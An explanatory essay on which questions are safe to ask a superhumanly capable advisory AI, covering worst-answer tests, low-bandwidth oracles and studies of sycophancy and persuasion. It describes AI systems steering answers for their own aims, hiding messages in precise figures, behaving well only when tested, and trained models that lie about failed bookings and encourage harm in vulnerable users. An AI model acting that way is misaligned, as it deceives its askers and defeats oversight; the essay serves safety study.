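# Which questions are safe to ask a superhumanly capable advisor

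## What an advisory AI is and how an answer can do harm

An advisory AI, which researchers call an oracle, affects the world only by answering questions. It does not move money or run machinery. The people who proposed this design wanted the knowledge of a system far more capable than themselves without giving it the power to act, because they could not be sure that its aims would match theirs. But the AI still affects the world through what people do after reading its answers.

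An advisor, whether human or machine, affects the world only through its answers. The asker is the person or organization that asks the question and acts on the answer. Advice from AI is already common. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, with applications in healthcare, research and education. Many of these systems also run code and browse the web, so they are not oracles in the strict sense, but a person who asks one for a diagnosis and follows its answer is in the position of an asker.

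### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of the early discussion. In an early statement of the idea, a December 2005 mailing-list message titled *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) argued that "answer this question" is an easier goal to specify than "remake the world as humanity would wish". He sketched an instruction to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages.

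The message also quotes another member of the list, Michael Wilson, who objected that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan of action allows it to optimise reality with the asker as its intermediary. Bostrom granted that askers would hold great power and that somebody would have to limit who could ask. But he argued that a wise asker could use the first questions to make later steps safer, while an unwise asker without an oracle would presumably build a dangerous AI that acts directly.

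*Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), is the main academic treatment. It reviews methods of controlling an oracle and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) calls oracles strictly safer than general AIs, but he also warns that people fall into traps, give in to social engineering (manipulation that exploits trust or fear) or come to depend on the machine.

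Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the oracle as one of four types of AI, which Grace (2014) lists in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, a sovereign pursues long-range objectives unsupervised, and a tool has no goals of its own. A pocket calculator already counts as a superhuman oracle for a very narrow subject. Bostrom thought a genie looked more dangerous than an oracle, because anyone who means to contain a genie tightly might as well ask it for blueprints and do the building themselves. He also noted that each type could more or less imitate the others. For example, an oracle in effect becomes a genie if the asker builds every blueprint it provides without understanding it.

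The best-known objection is older than the paper and the book. Enthusiasts for oracles often said that a system which only answers questions would need no goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied that a machine does not produce superhuman answers by default. It has to choose what to learn, distil its data and pick one response from an enormous number of possible ones, and all of that is a powerful search towards a target. A designer also cannot simply forbid side effects. A spinning hard drive moves matter outside the room by minute amounts, so merely by computing, the machine would break a rule against having any effect except through its answers. Yudkowsky did not say that an oracle was impossible to build, only that specifying one is a hard problem, which people overlook when they say that it would "just" answer questions. The point about hard drives mainly counts against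 clumsy specifications. The point about search is more fundamental, because it means we cannot simply assume that an answering machine is indifferent to everything, including what its answers bring about.

### The harms

A single answer can do damage in at least six ways.

- Computing it uses resources or takes actions nobody wanted. A team asks for a sharper climate forecast, and the advisor finds a flaw in its network isolation and commandeers other people's machines to run a bigger simulation.
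- It is true and dangerous to know. A health agency asks which mutations would let a bird flu spread between people, so that it can watch for them, and the correct list leaks.
- It is wrong and the asker believes it. An engineer accepts a figure for the safe load of a bridge that is twice the real one.
- The advisor picks it for its effect on the asker and not for its accuracy, which is called steering. A minister asks for the worst weakness in the power grid; there are four of about equal size, and the advisor names the one whose repair would bring more electricity to its own data centre. The answer is true.
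- It makes itself true. A trusted advisor announces that a bank will fail this month, the depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails: a self-fulfilling forecast.
- The asker misuses it. Bostrom's example in 2005 was a terrorist who asks for the best way to destroy the world.

Dangerous knowledge and misuse can do harm even when the advisor has no faults, and a more accurate advisor makes both worse. Companies already act on these risks. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That is a weaker result than finding that the models did help. The dependence that Armstrong mentions is not on the list because no single answer causes it. It builds up over hundreds of good answers, until the asker has lost the habit of working without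 the advisor, or the staff to do so.

### Three kinds of advisor

How much an asker should worry about each of these harms depends on what produces the answers. LessWrong distinguishes oracles that have goals from systems that only compute an output from an input. It helps an asker to divide the oracles with goals further, into advisors rewarded for accuracy and advisors with aims of their own. To see the difference, suppose shares in a certain chipmaker trade at $100 today, and someone asks what price they will close at next Friday.

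An honest and disinterested advisor reports its best estimate, say $104. The estimate may still be bad, the asker may bet a pension fund on it, and if the asker publishes it, buyers will rush in and move the price. But the advisor has no stake in these outcomes and did not choose the number with them in mind.

Now suppose the advisor was trained for accuracy, with a penalty equal to the square of the gap between its forecast and the closing price. If nobody reads the forecast and the closing price would vary around $104 with a standard deviation of $5, then $104 is still the best answer, with an expected penalty of 25. But suppose the market trusts the advisor so completely that a forecast of $1 would make lenders cut off the company's credit and bring the shares down to within a dollar of the forecast. The penalty would then be at most 1. An advisor trained only for accuracy would therefore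 do better by giving the forecast that ruins the company, even if it had nothing against the company. It would also do better if it were asked easier questions, which Yudkowsky jokes about with his picture of a universe tiled with tiny users asking tiny questions.

An advisor with aims of its own may also answer $104, and may be right for a hundred Fridays in a row, because a good record earns trust. Then, on a Friday when a false answer would serve its aims, it says $130 and the pension fund buys. It may not even need a false number if a few true remarks about a rival firm are enough to persuade the fund.

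On most Fridays, the asker sees the same answer from all three and cannot tell which one gave it. In 2012, a LessWrong commenter proposed testing an oracle's honesty with questions whose answers the asker already knows, reasoning that the oracle could never tell a test from a real request. That assumption was reasonable then but is weaker now, because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. Test questions can still expose incompetence, but correct answers to them are much weaker evidence of honesty if the advisor behaves well when it detects a test.

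LessWrong concludes that an oracle with goals is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones, and that anyone able to guarantee this could build a benevolent AI directly and skip the oracle. Bostrom, in Grace's summary, holds that an oracle may be useful even when its goals differ from the asker's. Which view is stronger depends on how much an answer can do. The pessimistic view is stronger if the advisor may write at any length to a reader who trusts it. If it may return only one number, which the asker can check before acting, it has far less opportunity to pursue its own goals.

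### Why no question is safe by itself

In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, posted on 27 January 2012, Armstrong (2012) asked LessWrong readers to suggest safe questions on behalf of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A commenter called Humbug wrote that asking for the sum of 1+1 could hardly lead to dangerous knowledge, and that it would be incredibly stupid to build a machine that takes over the universe to make sure of its answer. James Miller asked what would happen if the oracle devoted every resource it could get to looking for a contradiction in the Peano axioms, the basic rules from which mathematicians derive arithmetic. Such a contradiction would make the proof that 1+1 is 2 worthless. Humbug answered that no company would sell such an oracle, and that a reasonable one would stop at a good answer reached in reasonable time.

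Miller and Humbug were describing different machines. Miller's machine values every gain in certainty and gives no weight to the effort required, so even a small question can occupy it indefinitely, because there is always something left to double-check. Humbug's stops when the answer is good enough. Both machines receive the same question, so its wording cannot explain why one exchange is safe and the other catastrophic. Miller's machine is hypothetical, though, and the dispute gives no evidence that anyone will build it. Pocket calculators already answer the same question without harm. Humbug's appeal to commercial good sense does little to resolve the worry, because it concerns what a builder would intend, and the worry is that the builder will get something else.

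Another commenter, novalis, tried to solve the problem by opening each question with "Consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy". One objection was that energy spreads out but never disappears, so somebody has to define what counts as consuming it. Armstrong added that 100 kWh is enough to create a new agent, which could then do the work and bring back the answer. A limit written into the question depends on how the advisor interprets it. A timer on the power supply avoids this dependence, but it doesn't control what people do with the answer.

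The computer scientist Wei Dai thought the whole call was misconceived. Dai argued in the same thread that risk depends on at least six things: the oracle's design, its goals, its background knowledge, its containment, the question, and what people do with the answer. Because these interact, a question that is safe in one setting may be unsafe in another. For example, a committee might ask "Which of these two vaccines works better?" of a system whose training scored it against the results of past trials. If the committee accepts only a single letter as the reply and will run its own trial regardless, there is little room for harm. There is more room for harm if a minister asks a system of unknown training the same question, receives forty persuasive pages, and signs the order that afternoon.

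In 2019, after Dai had made this point, Armstrong returned to the subject with a contest offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle.

### The worst-answer test

A commenter called fiddlemath asked which questions would be safe to put to a machine if engineers had ensured that nothing left it except its answers, but nobody knew whether it was honest or shared the asker's aims.

We can therefore test a proposed question by considering what the worst available answer could make us do. The asker identifies the answers the arrangement allows, works out what he or she would do after reading each one, and judges the question by the most harmful result. In symbols, if *A* is the set of answers the advisor can return, *d*(*a*) is what the asker does after reading answer *a*, and *L* measures the harm of doing it, then the danger of asking is the maximum of *L*(*d*(*a*)) over every *a* in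 *A*.

In the share-price example, the possible harm depends on the arrangement. A fund that asks for a written report on the chipmaker, and will act on whatever it recommends, has set no bound on the harm, because *A* contains every possible text. Suppose instead that the fund accepts only "up" or "down" (a fixed-list answer), keeps the reply private, and has decided beforehand to stake at most $1 million. The worst answer then costs the fund about $1 million, whichever kind of advisor gave it.

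The test is deliberately harsh. It judges a question by its worst possible answer, however unlikely that answer is. This would be foolish with an honest advisor, since the same standard would rule out consulting a doctor. It is appropriate only when something may be selecting the answer against the asker's interests, which is the possibility to plan for when an advisor's aims are unknown. The test doesn't cover harm the machine does while it is computing, which needs separate physical and technical limits. It also assumes that askers can predict their own behaviour. They can when the answer is "up" or "down", but human beings, as Yudkowsky observed, are not secure systems, and they may not be able to predict what they will do after reading an essay by a superhuman persuader.

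A question can pass the test and still not be worth asking. Arbital's *Oracle*, a reference page on the same family of designs, describes a machine that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. It might be possible to build such a machine safely, but its proponents could not see how that ability would save the world. Turning down a risky answer can also be dangerous, as Bostrom pointed out in 2005, because the asker may go on to take a worse risk without one.

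## Choosing the subject: questions that need no model of the people asking

The worst-answer test assumes that an advisor can find the most damaging answer. To do this when advising a health minister, the advisor must predict what the minister will do after reading each possible answer, or estimate *d*(*a*) in the test's notation. An advisor that knew all of metallurgy but nothing about ministers could not tell which answer about alloys would lead the minister to sign a budget.

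Some questions require the advisor to model the person asking. Suppose a hospital manager asks, "What should I tell the nurses' union so that it accepts this pay offer?" A good answer depends on how the nurses will react and on what this manager can say convincingly. An advisor that can work this out can probably also work out which reply would persuade the manager. If the manager instead asks for the melting point of a steel, predictions about the manager would not improve the answer.

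### The argument for doing without human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the general case for building AI that knows as little as possible about people. They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns about what people value, approve of or do. Their main worry is that a system that models people can aim at what looks good to them in the time they have to judge it, rather than what they want on reflection.

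Their example is a city that wants an AI to design its mass transit. Engineers first run the system on data from invented cities, and each time it returns a plausible plan with metrics and supporting arguments. They argue that whether the city should trust the system depends on whether it models people. A plan that looks good is fair evidence of a good plan if the system doesn't model people, but if it does, the plan may look good because the system has learned what inspectors approve.

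An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose one plan in five is sound, and the inspectors pass 90% of sound plans and 10% of unsound ones. Out of 100 plans, they pass 18 sound ones and 8 unsound ones, so a plan that passes has a 69% chance of being sound. Now suppose the advisor knows the inspectors well enough to make its unsound plans look sound, so that 90% of those pass too. The inspectors then pass 18 sound plans and 72 unsound ones, so a plan that passes has a 20% chance of being sound, the same as before inspection.

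Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who revises only from past exam papers. The student's marks go up but become a worse measure of what the student knows. Avoiding human models does not fully remove the problem. Engineers who keep debugging a system until its plans pass will slowly select for plans that fool them, though this pressure is weaker than when the system itself searches for approval.

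Their other main argument is that bugs may make the first powerful system differ from its design, and the worst results seem to require information about people. For example, if a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, it is better that the objective was about puzzles than about human preferences. They also think that a system that models people accurately is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them.

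In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a design based on this idea, called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then inspect its computation with transparency tools to check that it involved nothing else. Without detailed models of human behaviour, the system should be much less able to deceive people. Hubinger did not consider this sufficient. He thought that the strongest possible problem-solvers would probably still develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that a system limited to technical problems might build another system without that limit.

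This approach has considerable drawbacks, most of which its proponents state themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant note that someone with a perfect theorem prover still has to work out how to use it to make the world better. Exact specifications tend to leave out things people care about, and a system that understands people can fill in some of the gaps. Copying human thought may also be the best way to do certain jobs. Hubinger added that STEM AI could not help researchers make later AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about humans. It might therefore speed up the building of dangerous AI without matching progress in controlling it. People who oversee a system's reasoning also teach it about themselves, so keeping it strictly ignorant of people would rule out such oversight, which might be the more valuable safeguard. Kumar and Garrabrant did not present their arguments as decisive.

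Most askers cannot choose a system without models of people, because today's commercial assistants learned from human writing and have these models whatever the question is. Choosing a technical subject does not remove them. But an honest answer to a technical question does not require knowledge of the reader, so the asker has grounds for suspicion if the answer varies with the reader.

### The different-asker test

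A practical way to choose a subject is to imagine the same question coming from someone with different hopes, a different job or a different audience. If the best answer would stay the same as long as the facts of the world did, the advisor doesn't need a model of the asker to give it.

| Question | Would the best answer change? | What the advisor must know about people |
|---|---|---|
| Does this theorem follow from these axioms? | No | Nothing |
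| Which chip layout meets this specification with the least power? | No, if the specification is complete | Nothing outside the specification |
| How far does this drug lower blood pressure in adults over 60? | No | How their bodies work, and whether they take the pills |
| Who will win the election? | Yes, if one asker will publish it and another won't | How millions of voters behave |
| Should I leave my job? | Yes | The asker's circumstances, values and likely reactions |
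| Write a speech that wins over this audience. | Yes | What moves the audience, and what the speaker will agree to say |

The theorem is the easiest case, and a proof is also the cleanest kind of technical answer. The chip question qualifies only because the asker has set limits on power, area, speed and cost. A phone maker and a data-centre operator want different things, so "design a good chip" leaves the advisor to guess who is asking and what they want. The limits remove most of this guessing, but they also make the asker responsible for anything left out. A company that forgets to mention durability may get a chip that fails after two years.

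Questions about drugs concern people, but mainly their bodies. A machine can measure blood pressure without modeling the patient's mind. Reported pain is harder to separate from the mind, because patients' expectations affect what they report. An asker who can choose between the two should ask about the measured outcome rather than the reported one.

Two private citizens who ask for an election forecast should get the same one. A broadcaster may need a different one, because viewers who hear it may change their minds about voting. So for this test, "the asker" has to include everyone who will read or hear the answer. Even the private forecast requires a detailed model of voters, and an advisor could use much of that model on the person who asked.

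Advice about a job fails this test outright because it requires a model of the person asking. That doesn't rule out asking for it, just as it doesn't rule out asking a friend. But good advice and manipulative advice are both tailored to the person receiving them, so the asker can't treat a close fit as a warning. Asking for a speech is riskier still, because a speech succeeds by changing people's minds, and the asker is the first person to read the draft.

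Anyone with several accounts can also run the test as an experiment by submitting the same question under different apparent identities and comparing the replies. If the blood-pressure figure is higher for the manufacturer than for a rival, something besides the medical facts is affecting the answer. A difference in the job advice would prove very little. The comparison cannot detect an advisor that misleads everybody in the same way.

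### Advisors that learn to please

Researchers have produced this kind of selective treatment in the laboratory. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to win thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users brought a chatbot therapist problems such as a temptation to abuse drugs. Only 2% of them gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage it in those users while giving appropriate advice to the rest.

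Nobody instructed the model to look for vulnerable people. It got higher ratings by telling users apart, and their backgrounds contained enough cues to do so. Standard tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did not help much. The experiment shows that training for approval can produce this kind of targeting. The users were simulated and the model is long out of date, so we can't tell from the experiment how common such targeting is now.

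Real people reward flattery too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and others that newer systems have since replaced. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. Across 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

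Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of live chat. The model either affirmed their conduct or disapproved of it. People in the affirming group rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In a related experiment with written scenarios, telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them rate it lower but did not reduce its influence. These experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from the disapproving model pushing people the other way.

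Conversations with AI assistants provide evidence on which subjects carry most risk. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's assistant, Claude, in one week of December 2025. It measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could give the user false beliefs, or that the user was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions. This potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on society and culture, with a similar rate for healthcare and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up some 40% of all use.

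This is roughly the order the different-asker test predicts. Among conversations that risked distorting beliefs, the most common mechanism was agreement with what the user already thought, and the most common topic was what someone else was thinking or feeling. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with disempowerment potential got more approval than average.

However, part of the contrast between subjects comes from how it was measured. One of the three scales gives the lowest score to conversations in which the AI assists only with "low-stakes or technical tasks", so a programmer who let Claude make every design decision might still get the lowest score. The classifiers also measured the potential for harm more than harm itself. Clear signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in only 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound,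 because people who regret following advice often don't come back to say so.

### How well AI can persuade

An advisor can please its users without being good at changing their minds. Several large experiments have directly measured how well models change people's minds by instructing the models to persuade.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. A model told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Giving models information about the person, such as their starting opinion and reasons for it, added only 0.43 points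 on average, and no more than one point under any method tested. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Because personal information has only a small effect, keeping an advisor ignorant of its particular asker may not make it safe. A stream of relevant-looking facts works on most people. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument, however, is about knowledge of people in general, which all of these models had from their training text. A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. The model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved differently with just 2% of its users, the ones it harmed.

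By 2026 the leading models could beat expert persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but the AI still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching them with transcripts and practice against the AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

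When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, about 51 words every 92 seconds, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. Much of the AI's strength comes from how much material it can give a reader, which fits the earlier finding about facts and evidence.

A smaller comparison gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all four chatbots arguing for immigration shifted people's views more than a video of a human advocate did. The video lasted under a minute and was not interactive. Hackenburg and colleagues had found in 2025 that the same model was 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, so the difference in format may explain much of the result.

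This evidence shows what an asker would face if an advisor tried to persuade them on subjects where opinions differ and there is no known correct answer to check against. It doesn't show that an advisor will try to persuade without being told to.

### Where the choice of subject falls short

The obvious objection is that the most valuable questions are about people. A government that asked only about alloys and enzymes would get little help with schools, wages or war. Hubinger replied that technical work alone, such as curing major diseases, could bring enormous benefits. His reply works well for a pharmaceutical company but poorly for a ministry of education, which mostly needs to ask about people.

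Sometimes people can answer the human part of a question themselves and ask the advisor the rest. The city in Kumar and Garrabrant's example could ask for the travel times, construction costs and flood risk of twelve specified routes, and let residents choose among them. But it would lose any insight the advisor had into what residents would come to like, and it would depend on its own staff to think of the right twelve routes.

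A capable advisor can learn a lot about its asker from the question alone. A request for a chip layout on a particular manufacturing process may narrow the field to a handful of companies, and the level of detail suggests how far along the project is. Spelling and units hint at the asker's country, and the wording may reveal which answer the asker hopes for. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who made them. Removing names from a question is still worth doing, but it offers little protection against an advisor far more capable than the asker. If a question passes the different-asker test, a good answer does not need such information, but the advisor may still have it.

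An advisor can also choose a technical answer for its effects, as it did with the minister and the power grid. If ten layouts for the chip meet the specification and use the same power, the advisor can return whichever suits it. The asker can reduce this freedom by adding a tie-breaking rule, such as the smallest area, or by asking for all ten.

A plain factual question does not stop an advisor from lying either. In another setting that Williams and colleagues built, the chatbot booked travel with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Whether a booking went through has the same correct answer for everyone. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, because users gave bad ratings when they heard about the failure. When the researchers filtered the lies out of the training data, it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

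Asking a question that has a right answer does not protect people much better. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard enough that people working alone got 47% right. Participants then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an always-wrong AI persuaded them 21% of the time and an always-right one 67%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. All of these questions pass the different-asker test, but it was finding out whether the last answer had been correct that helped people. A technical subject is useful largely because it makes that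 feedback easier to arrange.

Another, more hopeful objection is that the danger comes from how an advisor chooses its answers, not from what it knows about people. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a system can predict human behaviour, including the effects of its own answers, without choosing answers for those effects. They require that training never reward a prediction for what happens after somebody reads it. The system would learn to explain a fixed body of data, with no feedback from user ratings or later events. If this worked, someone could ask the predictor the election question without giving it an incentive to influence the vote.

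This is a serious alternative to avoiding human models, and it would keep most of the valuable questions available. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for such a system, but parts of the design are still unspecified and their proof depends on several assumptions. Commercial assistants do not meet the main requirement. Sharma and colleagues note that human feedback is still central to training them, so people's reactions to answers help shape later answers. Users can't change how a developer trained an assistant, but they can still ask about the drug's effect on blood pressure without asking how to announce it.

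## Limiting the form of the answer: fixed lists and short replies

An asker who doesn't trust the advisor, even on a technical subject, can decide in advance which replies to accept. The fund did this when it accepted only "up" or "down" as an answer about the chipmaker's shares.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a low-bandwidth oracle, because very little information passes from the machine to its users. They assume the worst about the machine. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it values escape from its confinement above any other reward, and at least one message exists that would persuade people to release it. The design keeps that message out of its reach:

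1. The asker writes a list *L* of answers that he or she judges harmless.
2. The asker decides how and when to score the answer.
3. The advisor picks one answer from the list.
4. The asker acts on it and observes what happens.
5. The advisor receives its score and the episode ends.

The advisor's score must not depend on anything that happens after the episode. Otherwise, the advisor could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

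The list alone does not tell the advisor what the asker wants to know. A list of five companies could go with a question about the best share to buy or the likeliest bankruptcy, and the scoring rule settles which. For the share that will perform best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the final rank of the advisor's pick. With five companies, the top performer earns (5 − 1)/4 = 1. The second earns 0.75, the third 0.5, the fourth 0.25 and the last 0.

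The advisor's answer depends on the details of the scoring rule. A volatile company that finishes first half the time and last the other half scores 0.5 on average, while one that always finishes second scores 0.75. The advisor will therefore name the steady company, even if the volatile one triples in price whenever it wins. An asker who cares about profit should score profit instead of rank.

### How much a list limits steering

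A short calculation shows how much damage an advisor can do by choosing the worst answer on a list. Let *h*(*a*) be the probability that acting on answer *a* leads to disaster. If the asker drew one of the *m* answers by lot, the risk would be the average of these probabilities, which we can call *p*. The probabilities therefore add up to *m* × *p*. None of them is negative, so no single one can be larger than their sum:

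maximum of *h*(*a*) ≤ *m* × *p*

The worst answer on a list of *m* is at most *m* times as risky as one picked at random. If a list has 32 answers and picking one at random carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, the worst answer carries a risk of at most 32 in 10,000, or 0.32%. The risk is that high only if the other 31 answers are safe and the advisor picks the dangerous one.

The asker doesn't need to know which answer is the dangerous one. It may even change from day to day, depending on facts that only the advisor knows. On any given day, the risk from the worst answer is no greater than the sum of the risks from all the answers.

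Similar arithmetic supports the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (announced in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer ranks the actions that people might ordinarily take by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a proof that a quantilizer takes any particular action at most 1/*q* times as often as those people would. Picking the single best of 32 equally likely answers corresponds to *q* = 1/32.

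The number of possible answers matters here, not their length. If an asker writes 32 plans of forty pages each, an advisor that picks one conveys only five bits, the equivalent of five yes/no choices. Even a very short reply can escape the limit, as the following figures show. They all assume a random-answer risk of 1 in 10,000.

| Form of the answer | Possible answers | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
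| Yes or no | 2 | 0.02% |
| One item from a list of 32 | 32 | 0.32% |
| A whole-number percentage | 101 | 1.01% |
| Any one word from a vocabulary of 20,000 | 20,000 | No limit below 100% |
| Twenty yes/no answers | 1,048,576 | No limit below 100% |

A precise number can even contain a message. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong imagines asking an AI for a company's profit next year and receiving the figure £192,116,518,914.20. If the digits are split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, and each number is replaced by the matching letter of the alphabet, they spell SUPERINT. The owner follows the suggestion, builds a superintelligence, and earns exactly that sum. The example is fanciful, but a fourteen-digit figure can encode a hundred trillion different messages, so software should round a number before anyone reads it.

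### What the limit assumes

The asker needs a believable estimate of the random-answer risk, which can come from past experience. If an agency has funded 10,000 projects of a certain kind without a disaster, a standard statistical rule puts the risk per project below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Multiplying by 32 gives a limit of about 1% for a list of 32 similar projects. A general choosing among war plans has no such record and can't estimate the risk this way.

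An estimate of the risk must also account for how people react to advice. People would not close a hospital because of a dice roll over a list of options, but they might if a trusted advisor picked "close" from that list. The right figure is the risk if someone secretly picked the answer at random and everyone involved believed it came from the advisor.

People follow advice that is little more than an instruction. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), an AI advised players of the negotiation game Diplomacy by recommending moves or suggesting messages to send to other players. The players accepted the recommended moves more often than the messages, and novices accepted both more often than veterans. This suggests that an asker should not count on people ignoring a bare answer, though it doesn't show that brevity itself makes people trust advice, since the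 two kinds of advice differ in more than length.

Harms have to be counted without subtracting benefits. If one answer on a list would save 1,000 lives and another would kill 900 people, the list's average effect is positive, but an advisor can still choose the answer that kills 900. Carey finds the same problem with the guarantee for quantilizers, which fails when unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad.

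The advisor must have no way to send information other than its choice from the list. If it can choose when to reply, the delay is part of the answer. The asker should also count a refusal to answer as an entry on the list. The advisor must not write the list either, because it could fill it with answers that suit it.

Finally, the calculation covers only one question. If a hundred unrelated questions each carry a risk of 0.32%, the total risk may reach 32%. If the answers can work together, as the parts of one long message do, the number of possible combinations multiplies with each question, and the calculation soon puts no useful limit on the risk.

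### Questions whose best answer survives being given

The asker reads the answer before the advisor receives its score, so the answer can change the outcome it is supposed to predict. Some questions avoid this problem, such as which of eight ore samples contains the most gold, because the correct answer does not depend on what anybody says about the samples.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow questions that meet a weaker condition, which they call top answer preserving. They add a blank answer, ∅, to the list and require that

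argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

where "argmax" means the answer with the highest expected reward. In words, the answer that would have been best if the advisor had said nothing must still be best when the advisor gives its answer. The outcome may shift, provided that the same answer stays on top.

Suppose four shares, A, B, C and D, would rise by 10%, 6%, 5% and 1% over the next week if the advisor said nothing. An investment fund publishes the advisor's pick, and the publicity adds 2 percentage points to that share's rise. If the advisor names A, A rises by 12% and finishes first. If the advisor names B, B rises by 8% and finishes behind A. Only A earns the full reward, so the question passes.

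Now suppose the publicity adds 6 points. B would rise by 12% if the advisor named it, and C by 11%, so either would beat A's 10%. The question fails because the advisor can earn the full reward with A, B or C, and is free to choose among them for some other reason. In this example, the question passes only if the publicity adds less than A's four-point lead. The fund can't know the lead in advance, but it can reduce its own effect by keeping the pick private and buying only a few shares.

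The condition gives the right incentive to an advisor rewarded for accuracy, but an advisor with aims of its own may give up the reward and name D anyway. The fund has to rely on the short list and the size of its stake for protection against such an advisor.

### Comparing the advisor's pick with a random one

Some answers are hard to score even after the outcome is known. If an agency funds the research project that the advisor recommends and the project does moderately well, nobody knows whether another project would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding both the recommended project and another drawn at random from the list, then rewarding the advisor according to how much better its choice did. The judges can assess this subjectively.

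Suppose the agency has 32 proposals and money for two. It funds the advisor's pick and one of the other 31, chosen at random. After a year, the advisor gets 1 point if the judges prefer its pick and 0 if they prefer the random project. If the judges rank projects correctly, the project with true rank *r* beats 32 − *r* of the 31 others, so its chance of winning is (32 − *r*)/31, the same as the share-picking reward. The best project always wins, the fifth-best wins 87% of the time, and the worst never wins. On average, the advisor has the same incentive as if the agency had funded and ranked all 32 projects, but half the money goes to a project chosen at random.

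The judges should not know which project the advisor picked, or their opinion of the advisor will affect their verdict. But even if they don't know, the advisor is still rewarded for predicting what will impress them in a year, so it may pick a project with quick, showy results over one that would cure a disease in ten years.

*Contest*, the announcement of Armstrong's 2019 competition, uses the same method to choose among a million AI safety projects. At a random-answer risk of 1 in 10,000, a list that long gives no protection, and no agency could check every entry. Its staff would have to shorten the list first, and the advisor could then find only the best of the projects they had kept.

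### The 2019 contest

The contest set aside $350 for the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle, the same amount for a different design, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. After reading some early entries, Armstrong added that each entry should specify the length of the episode and explain how to calculate the outcome by the end of the episode. Entrants could run the oracle only once per episode, and anyone who wanted to use several oracles on one problem had to justify it.

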